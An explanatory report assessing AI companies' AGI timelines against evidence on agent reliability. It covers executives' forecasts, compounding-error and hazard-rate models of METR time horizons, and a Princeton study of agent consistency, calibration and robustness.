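# Are AI companies' AGI timelines credible while their systems remain unreliable?

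## What the companies have said and what they mean by AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Leaders of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) have put dates on its arrival. Their most recent statements range from "already here" to the end of the decade. Their systems still fail at some tasks that people find easy, and users often cannot tell in advance which ones. The leaders mean quite different things by "AGI", and a single leader's meaning sometimes differs from one month to another, so how far these failures count against a date depends on what that leader promised.

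Much of the dispute concerns agents. An agent works towards a goal it has been given by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's records, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Capability means what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average score over many test tasks. Reliability means how consistently the system succeeds, how well a user can predict its failures, and how little harm those failures do. An agent that books the right flight on six attempts out of ten is capable of the task, but too unreliable for most people to trust it with a credit card.

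GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, illustrates the gap. It scored 98% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. It also helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The article also gives two scores for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent in an unfamiliar game without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard test, which deletes the model's reasoning after every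 move, and 99.9% with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning.

Both runs used the same model, so a critic can accurately quote the low number and OpenAI the high one. Astra's success on an easy task depended heavily on the software around it, which is a concern for anyone deciding whether to rely on the model.

### The dates

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and most people in this argument start from that definition. It requires both breadth (most work) and autonomy (nobody directing each action). In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". TIME set that line beside the charter's wording. The post gave no date for AGI. The nearest thing to a deadline, as Fortune (2025)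 noted, was a prediction that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025.

OpenAI's October 2025 targets are more useful because they describe jobs. On a livestream that month, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented a roadmap with an AI "research intern" by September 2026 that would significantly speed up human research, The Decoder reported. An automated researcher would follow by March 2028, which Pachocki described as able to deliver larger research projects autonomously. Altman called both targets "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the first target, it described the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This requires only modest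 reliability, since a person chooses the task and stays in charge, whereas the system targeted for 2028 would work without that person.

Altman's dates for AGI proper then moved closer. In February 2026 he spoke of 2028. Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), in TIME, reports that by August he was saying OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of the year, and that Mark Chen, who leads research there, put the company about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), which summarised the interview, pointed out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. Altman closely tied his idea of AGI to a model's ability to invent things, which is a narrower and more personal test than the charter's.

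Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given a similar figure in the spring, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. In remarks quoted by R&D World, he added that this AGI would still be "jagged", the industry's word for a system that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. On 3 September, eight days after TIME published Chen's 80%, Brockman told reporters at the Astra briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) collects these remarks and concludes that the term had become marketing.

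Altman made his newest forecast on 1 December 2026, at a conference held by Amazon's cloud division. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that he expected progress to speed up again in 2027 and said OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of. It would be hard to name an observation that could show this forecast to be wrong.

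At Davos in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a prediction that people still quote, that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) gives that wording, and NDTV reports that he expected the milestone not much later than 2027. His position is commonly shortened to "2026 or 2027", the dates he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 by extrapolating the trends of the time. Three years from the Davos prediction is January 2028.

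Musk has attached dates to at least two different thresholds. In 2024 he defined AGI as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it by 2026. In July 2026, Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) reported a longer forecast. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el avance de la IA* (2026), Musk told The Economist that AI could exceed the sum of all human intelligence in about five years. That threshold is far higher, so the later date does not mean he backed away from his 2024 forecast. In September, an X user asked him how close xAI's upcoming Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and Musk replied, without defining AGI, that it would be Grok 5, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话* (2026).

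| Speaker | When | Claim | What AGI means in it | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Jan 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it"; the charter has most economically valuable work, done autonomously | None | TIME |
| Altman | Oct 2025 | Research "intern", then a "legitimate AI researcher" | Not AGI; two research jobs | Sept 2026; March 2028 | Engadget |
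| Altman | Feb 2026 | Superintelligence, or AGI-level ability, within two years | Not specified | 2028 | NDTV |
| Altman | Aug 2026 | A system he will consider AGI | Close to the ability to invent new things | End of 2026 | Infobae |
| Brockman | Spring 2026 | "70 to 80% there" | Uneven ability above a high floor for computer work | About 2028 | R&D World |
| Brockman | Sept 2026 | Personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI | Left to users | Reached | Fried |
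| Amodei | Jan 2025 | AI passes people in two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to Jan 2028 | The Free Press Journal |
| Hassabis | Jan 2026 | 5 to 10 years away | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | 2031 to 2036 | Davos interview |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | AGI "on the horizon" | As in January, so far as he has said | 2029 or 2030 | NDTV |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | Two to three years away | The full cognitive range of the brain | 2028 or 2029 | WSJ Magazine profile |
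| Musk | 2024 | "Probably next year, within two years" | Smarter than the smartest human | 2025 or 2026 | NDTV |
| Musk | July 2026 | About five years | More than the sum of human intelligence | About 2031 | Infobae |
| Musk | Sept 2026 | It will be Grok 5 | Not specified | Release of Grok 5 | 凤凰网 |

### How Hassabis's estimate moved

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, ran it for years and recently became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He has long had a reputation for caution about AGI, which is why his change of date in 2026 drew so much attention. At Davos in January, he said AGI was five to ten years off. He defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity behind general relativity or a new genre of art, and then added physical skill. He said current systems were "nowhere near" that,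 however many mathematical puzzles they solved. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) transcribed the exchange and compared it with a talk at Stanford a few months later, in which Hassabis said "2030 plus or minus a year".

In October, Hassabis shortened his estimate again, telling WSJ Magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". The profile, which appears in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, gives his view from earlier in the year as three to five years, which fits what he said in May but not in January. The midpoint of his range, converted to calendar dates, moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029, more than four years closer in nine months. He also became more confident, narrowing the range from five years to one.

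A less demanding definition of AGI does not seem to explain much of this. The October definition still requires the full cognitive range of the brain, although it omits the athletes and robots of the Davos version. He has cited the progress of agents as one reason. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he described today's agents as practice for AGI. It also reports that, as recently as April, he thought AI still lacked the ability to learn continuously from experience, hold on to memory over long tasks, and reason without basic slips.

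Marcus says AGI will not arrive this decade, for the reasons Hassabis himself gave at Davos in January. His objection is weak if it is only that Hassabis changed his mind, because forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and Hassabis's two ranges meet at 2031. It is stronger as an objection to the kind of evidence used to justify the change. Agents that finish longer jobs are evidence of growing capability, and perhaps of better memory. They are less clearly evidence that a system can learn on the job as a new employee does or produce a new theory of physics, both of which Hassabis's definition requires.

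### How much reliability each definition demands

Suppose an agent gets a routine office task right nine times in ten and fails without warning the other time. Whether that counts against a claim of AGI depends heavily on who made the claim.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in the spring that AGI had already arrived. Reliability hardly matters under his definition, which an agent could meet by creating one briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, even if a thousand other apps failed. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero, so he was not claiming that they could run a company.

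Brockman's spring definition is more ambiguous. He allowed for uneven performance but set a minimum: for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, "the AI will be able to do that". "Able" could mean that the system sometimes succeeds, in which case an agent that succeeds nine times in ten easily meets the minimum. It could also mean that an employer can hand the task over and stop checking, which the same agent is not reliable enough to allow. Much of the public dispute over AGI is between these two readings, and Brockman did not choose between them.

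The words "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter favor the stricter reading. If someone must check all ten results to find the bad one, that person is still doing part of the job, even if the average result is better than a human's. But the definition covers only "most" work, so OpenAI could meet it while its systems remained unfit for a large minority of occupations.

Amodei's wording defines reliability relative to humans, who also make errors. An agent that is right nine times in ten is better than almost all humans at a task most people get right seven times in ten, but much worse than humans at payroll. Since he claims superiority at almost all tasks, the agent's error rate has to be lower than the human rate on nearly all of them, but it need not be low in absolute terms.

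The word "all" makes Hassabis's definition of AGI the strictest of the companies', because a single lasting gap would disqualify a system. He treats consistency as one of the problems still to solve, so an unreliable agent would not qualify. His proposed "Einstein Test", however, does not measure consistency. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system could pass by succeeding once in a hundred attempts and still make mistakes managing a calendar.

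Some critics go further and include the error rate in the definition of AGI. They argue that if people do a task correctly 99.999% of the time, an AGI must do at least as well. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten errs 10,000 times as often as that. The standard only requires AGI to match people, even if it sounds extreme, and customers may apply it without thinking in work such as processing payments.

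The same failure can therefore refute one claim about AGI without refuting another. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench counts heavily against the claim that AGI, in the charter's sense, arrived in September 2026. It doesn't count against Huang's version, or contradict Hassabis, who agrees that present systems fall short and expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. A failure today counts against a future date only if systems are improving too slowly to meet it. On AutomationBench, the rate of improvement supports the later dates, since OpenAI's previous model scored 13.3%.

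More careful forecasters have started to avoid the term "AGI". *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi's survey of predictions from November 2026, separates AI that fully automates AI research from AI that can do all digital tasks, and gives odds for specific years. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a milestone of this kind, so it is easier to check than anything the company has said about AGI.

### Accuracy, sincerity and support

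Critics who call these dates "hype" may mean that the forecast will turn out false, that the speaker does not believe it, or that the evidence offered does not justify it. These charges are independent, so a forecast could come true even if the speaker did not believe it or had little evidence for it.

Accuracy has to wait for the dates to pass, though some already have, Musk's 2024 deadline nearly among them.

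Sincerity is harder to judge from outside, and the record is mixed. About two weeks after the January 2025 post, amid rumours that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, which someone interested only in excitement would not have done. In August 2026, however, he promised AGI by the end of the year, and within days he was calling it "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". These views are compatible, but together they allow him to say in January 2027 either that he was right or that the question never meant much. Hassabis, who complained at Davos about people turning AGI into a marketing term, has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. That is a reason to discount his tone a little, but much weaker evidence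 that he disbelieves his dates. Companies also have a financial motive to exaggerate, but that does not show that any of them did.

The charge about support is the easiest to check, and it applies most strongly to Brockman's September announcement. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) compared the launch materials with the charter and found no GDPval score for Astra. GDPval is OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. It covers 44 occupations and is closer to the charter's wording than any other benchmark the company runs. The scores OpenAI did publish, on mathematics, puzzles and software exploits, come from closed problems with checkable answers. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, said that Astra's result on that benchmark was not proof of AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the real world.

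The missing score does not show that Astra would have done badly, and even a high score would have measured single tasks rather than whole jobs held over months. Opinion inside OpenAI also varied. Pachocki published an essay on Astra called "An Alien Mind", and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* interprets its ending as a clear statement that the company had not yet reached AGI. Brockman may well believe what he told reporters, and he may be right on a loose enough definition, but OpenAI has not yet made the case that Astra meets the company's own definition.

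## The mathematics of errors in long tasks

The best-known argument against giving an AI agent a job that lasts for months is that the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any single error ruins the task. The chance of success is then p^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes a 10-step task on 90% of attempts, a 100-step task on 37%, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

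Hassabis made this argument himself at a Google event in 2025, warning that a 1% error rate over 5,000 planning steps "compounds like compound interest" until the answer is no better than random, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors*. The formula gives a much worse result, a chance of less than one in a billion trillion of completing the run without errors. To have even odds over 5,000 steps, the agent could make only about one error in 7,200 steps. Hassabis still told the same audience to expect AGI within ten years, so he evidently did not regard the error rate as fixed.

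Solving the formula for n gives ln 0.5 / ln p as the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time (ln is the natural logarithm). That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. Pessimists point out that even at 99.9% accuracy, the agent fails half the time on tasks of about 700 steps. To optimists, the important point is that a gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely register on a test of single steps, let the agent go ten times as far. Both points follow from the formula, but the two sides disagree about how low the error rate is and how fast it is falling, which can't be derived from the formula.

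The formula's assumptions are easier to challenge than its algebra. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied it to language models, which write one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists the assumptions of this version: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Under these assumptions, a model with a 1% error rate would have a 50% chance of going wrong within about 70 tokens. Agents that complete programming jobs lasting several hours write far more than that, so either fatal errors are very rare per token or the agents repair many of their mistakes.

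Miranda suggests testing p^n against a model in which an agent that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at each later step. If it goes wrong at 1% of steps and has a 20% chance per step of recovering, in the long run it is on track about 95% of the time. With even a modest ability to notice mistakes, then, the model predicts a steady error rate, whereas under p^n the chance of success falls toward zero as tasks get longer. This applies only where mistakes are reversible, which excludes errors such as sending a payment to the wrong account when the agent can't take it back.

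### A half-life for agents

"Step" is a vague unit because people can divide the same task into different numbers of steps. A more practical unit is the time a person would need. METR, a research non-profit, gives agents software and research tasks that take people a known amount of time. It then reports each agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) explained METR's early data fairly well by assuming that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Statisticians call that chance the hazard rate.

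If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

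Under this model, the length of task an agent completes with probability p is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each further "nine" (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten. Ord could check only the 80% figure. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, compared with 0.32 under a constant hazard rate, and Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

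The most useful idea in Ord's paper is still that a reliability gap can be expressed as a delay, which puts a number on the general complaint that agents are unreliable. Horizons were then doubling about every seven months, so the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. Each extra nine of reliability would take about two more years.

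Ord noticed that the human results did not fit a constant hazard. The people METR tested succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the human curve may only have looked flatter because it pooled people of different skill. In a footnote, Ord warned that pooling easy and hard tasks could distort the AI curves in the same way.

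### Hamilton's fit and Ord's retraction

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to change over time. The chance of lasting to time t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the overall scale and k, the shape, determines how the hazard changes. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. Below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises, as with a car part wearing out. Every model had a shape below 1. The best models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a shape of about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but Hamilton found no sign that their shape was getting closer to the human one.

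Ord changed his mind within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and put their shape parameter at about 0.6. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better.

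For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape means that an agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon and less often on shorter ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours completes a task four times that long on about 6% of attempts if the hazard is constant, and on about 20% if the shape is 0.6. On a one-hour task, it fails 2.5% of the time with a constant hazard and 9% with a shape of 0.6, a difference that someone assigning hour-long tasks all day would notice.

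The data do not show which curve is right. METR uses a third curve, a logistic in the logarithm of task length, and Hamilton found that it fitted about as well as the Weibull, with each fitting better for seven models. The curves nearly coincide around 50% success, where most of the information is, and separate at the extremes. Ord noted that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve, and he called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would require more than 10,000 tasks, while METR's public set has 228.

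### From a 27-hour horizon to 99% reliability

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the longest 50% horizon among public models at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. From those two numbers, Ord's method gives how long a task such an agent can complete at higher success rates, and how long it will be until agents reach each of those rates on 27-hour tasks.

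| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Months until 27 hours | Longest task, shape 0.6 | Months until 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 | 4.1 hours | 10 |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 | 70 minutes | 16 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 | 1.4 minutes | 37 |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 34 | 2 seconds | 57 |

In the 99% row, a constant hazard gives a starting point of about 23 minutes, which is 27 hours divided by 69. Returning to 27 hours takes about 6 doublings, or 22 months, which counted from November 2026 gives September 2028. With a shape of 0.6, the starting point is under 2 minutes, and reaching 27 hours takes about 10 doublings, or 37 months, which gives December 2029.

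Hassabis's range of 2028 or 2029 includes both dates. OpenAI's automated researcher, due in March 2028, would come before either. By then the same trend would put the 50% horizon near 590 hours, or roughly 15 working weeks, and the 99% horizon between half an hour and eight and a half hours. Such a system might complete a large research project about half the time and still need someone to check an afternoon's work. OpenAI has not said how much checking it expects, so it is unclear whether this would count as delivering larger projects autonomously.

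These estimates assume that the doubling time holds. If it were seven months, as METR reported in 2025, the waits would be 43 and 71 months. The estimates also assume that every horizon grows at the same rate, so that better models shift the curve without changing its shape. The evidence for this second assumption is decent but limited. In METR's early data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days, and Hamilton saw no trend in the curve's shape, but nobody has measured a doubling time for the 99% horizon.

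A bigger weakness is that the 99% figures lie at an edge of the curve where the tests were uninformative, and had to be extrapolated from the middle. The two seconds in the bottom row should not be taken literally. Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) allowed for wide differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's figure was low because some of METR's task lengths are rough estimates, and Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. The fitting procedure also affects the estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that a technical setting in its software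 had made the curves slightly too shallow, which generally lowered the 80% horizons.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The number of doublings needed to reach a given horizon is therefore less certain than the time each doubling takes.

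The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) allows for a nonlinear relation between the two and finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The 23 minutes in the table is in that range, so a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length. The type of work matters even more. METR (2026) reported in a January note that horizons for operating a computer by sight had been 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, so the 27 hours can't be assumed to hold for office work in general.

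Demanding 99% reliability over 27 hours is also open to question, because the people in METR's early tests were far from it, succeeding 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. They were engineers recruited for the test, working on unfamiliar problems, and an employee who knows the job would presumably do better. The comparison still matters for a claim like Amodei's, which is relative to human performance. On tasks of this kind, an agent may pass the human standard years before it reaches the 99% that matters to employers who want to stop checking its work.

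### Why one curve cannot show how agents fail

Hamilton took a shape parameter below 1 as an encouraging sign that agents "get better over time", overcoming problems as they go. Ord had already hinted at a different explanation in a footnote, which a small numerical example can illustrate.

Suppose an agent never makes an error on half of its tasks and gets each step right 98% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%. It completes 57% of tasks that take 100 steps, compared with the 37% that p^n gives for a uniform 99%, and 51% of tasks that take 200 steps. The failure rate falls from 43% in the first hundred steps to 10% in the next hundred, among tasks that get that far, because most of the hard tasks have already failed. The chance of failure at each step is constant within every task, but someone who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes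 more reliable as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. In a standard model where tasks differ in difficulty, a curve of success against task length sets only a lower limit on the shape within a task. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than any value Hamilton found for the best models.

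This undercuts Hamilton and Ord's explanation for the curve, but not the curve itself. Someone who gives an agent a random task from METR's mix faces the pooled success rate, whatever produced it, so the table above is only as accurate as the curve's fit. But if hazards really fell over the course of a task, developers could hope to train agents to recover faster, as Hamilton recommended, whereas if a minority of tasks is just too hard, they need to make agents able to solve those tasks.

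Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can supply some of the missing information. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, and squaring it has the same effect as doubling the total hazard. With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length doubles the total, so two successes on a one-hour task should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task. Doubling the total takes less than twice the length if the hazard rises during a task, and more if it falls.

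In the earlier of METR's two public releases, GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a 74-minute task. Under a constant hazard, the second task would be two hours long, so the much shorter time points to a rising hazard. The results for all five leading models in that release also pointed to a rising hazard when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. No model in either release showed a falling hazard at the usual 95% confidence level.

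These results depend on several assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data. Runs of a task must be independent, and the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks. A two-hour task must also behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. In the newer release, evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing. That restriction removes most of the long tasks. METR (2026) reported at release that it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimates for the rest.

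Zhao cautions that a rising hazard could reflect the compounding of errors that Hassabis described, but it could also mean that tasks which take people longer are disproportionately harder for AI, so that an agent either can do a given task or can't. In the extreme case, where every task is always solved or never solved, succeeding on two attempts at a task is exactly as likely as succeeding on one, and the method returns an infinitely steep rise in hazard even though no errors have compounded.

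### Random failures and failures tied to particular tasks

In METR's records, an AI's repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than the usual formulas imply. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of runs in which one AI attempted one task several times. In 83% of the sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with a success rate that depended only on the AI and the task's length.

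Tasks of equal length are not equally hard, which the 60% figure does not account for. This contributes to the gap and is probably its main cause. Runs may also have failed together for incidental reasons, such as a fault in shared equipment. Zhao looked for extra agreement between runs launched in the same batch and found none overall, but the check would usually have missed a modest effect.

Two agents that each succeed on half of all attempts at one-hour tasks would both get a 50% horizon of one hour from METR, even if their failures follow different patterns. Suppose Agent A has an even chance of success on every attempt, while Agent B always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half. Over four attempts at the same task, A succeeds at least once 94% of the time and all four times 6% of the time. For B, both figures are 50%. Researchers call the chance of at least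 one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. A wide gap between the two indicates that success varies randomly between attempts at the same task.

Repeated attempts help A a great deal when someone can easily recognize a correct answer, and software that picks the best of several attempts exploits this. Repetition doesn't help B, but an employer can learn which tasks B can do. If B gets the monthly payroll right in January, it will get it right in February, whereas A's success in January is only weak evidence that it will succeed again. For work that repeats, B is much more reliable than A, though their average scores are identical.

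For an agent with a constant hazard and tasks of uniform difficulty, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. For B, it would be no shorter. Merlet Echavarría, whose figures Zhao reports, found that for real agents it was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter, depending on the release.

The distinction affects how much today's failures count against the companies' timelines. If most failures are confined to particular tasks, much of what customers experience as unreliability is missing capability, and a model that can do more tasks will also fail less often. That favors the companies, whose argument rests on rising capability. In that case, an agent in the table's 99% row may be unable to do one short task in a hundred but make no random slips on the other ninety-nine.

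But an employer who gives an agent a new task does not know whether the agent can do it. Unless the agent can tell them, someone has to check the result, which falls short of the autonomy described in OpenAI's charter. METR repeated each task with identical instructions, but customers word the same request differently from day to day. If small changes in wording turn success into failure, an agent that looks like B in METR's records will behave much more like A at work.

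## Controlled tests of whether agents succeed consistently

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Princeton University researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether rewording a request changes an agent's results, and whether the agent can tell when it has probably failed. They gave two sets of tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had produced only small improvements in reliability. If so, rising benchmark scores are weaker evidence for the companies' AGI timelines than they seem. But the study's detailed scores are more encouraging than its overall conclusion, at least for some kinds of work.

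One set of tasks was GAIA, 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds into a single correct answer. People typically answer more than 90% correctly. The other set was tau-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and must leave the booking database in exactly the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. Their protocol called for five attempts at each task with identical instructions, plus further runs with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats.

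### What the researchers measured

Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, matches its results. Safety is how rarely the agent breaks the rules of the job and how little harm the breaches do. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers left safety out because averaging would hide rare but disastrous failures.

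Their measure of outcome consistency is easy to misread. If an agent solves a task on a share p of its attempts, the task scores (2p − 1)². A task solved in four of five attempts has a p of 0.8 and scores 0.36. A task solved in all five scores 1, and one solved in three scores 0.04. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

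An agent that succeeds once in five attempts also scores 0.36, and one that fails all five scores a perfect 1, because the formula measures only how repeatable the outcome is. The weakest agent on GAIA answered 12.9% of the questions correctly but had an outcome consistency of 0.84, matching the highest score among the 15 agents. An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated outcome consistency, so scores quoted from it may be wrong.

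### Which kinds of reliability improved

The group publishes exact scores on a dashboard, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The GAIA scores below come from its *Benchmark*, and its *Provider* shows which of the models are Google's.

| Test | Model and release date | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Accuracy kept after rewording | Accuracy kept with tool faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
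| tau-bench | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Oct 2024 | 42.3% | Not comparable (old formula) | 0.53 | 0.42 | 74% | 81% |
| tau-bench | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 87% | 100% |
| tau-bench | GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 100% | 100% |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 82% | 95% |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 86% | 99% |
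| GAIA | GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 91% | 100% |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 88% | 100% |

Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. On tau-bench, that gap was 47 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11 for GPT-5.5. Newer models' stated confidence is much closer to their overall success rate.

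Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination matters more to an employer who wants to check only the doubtful results. It improved on tau-bench, but on GAIA Google's newest model scored lower than its model from a year earlier. One plausible reason is that the mistakes a better model still makes are the ones it can't detect. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing, which is too late if an agent has already cancelled the wrong booking.

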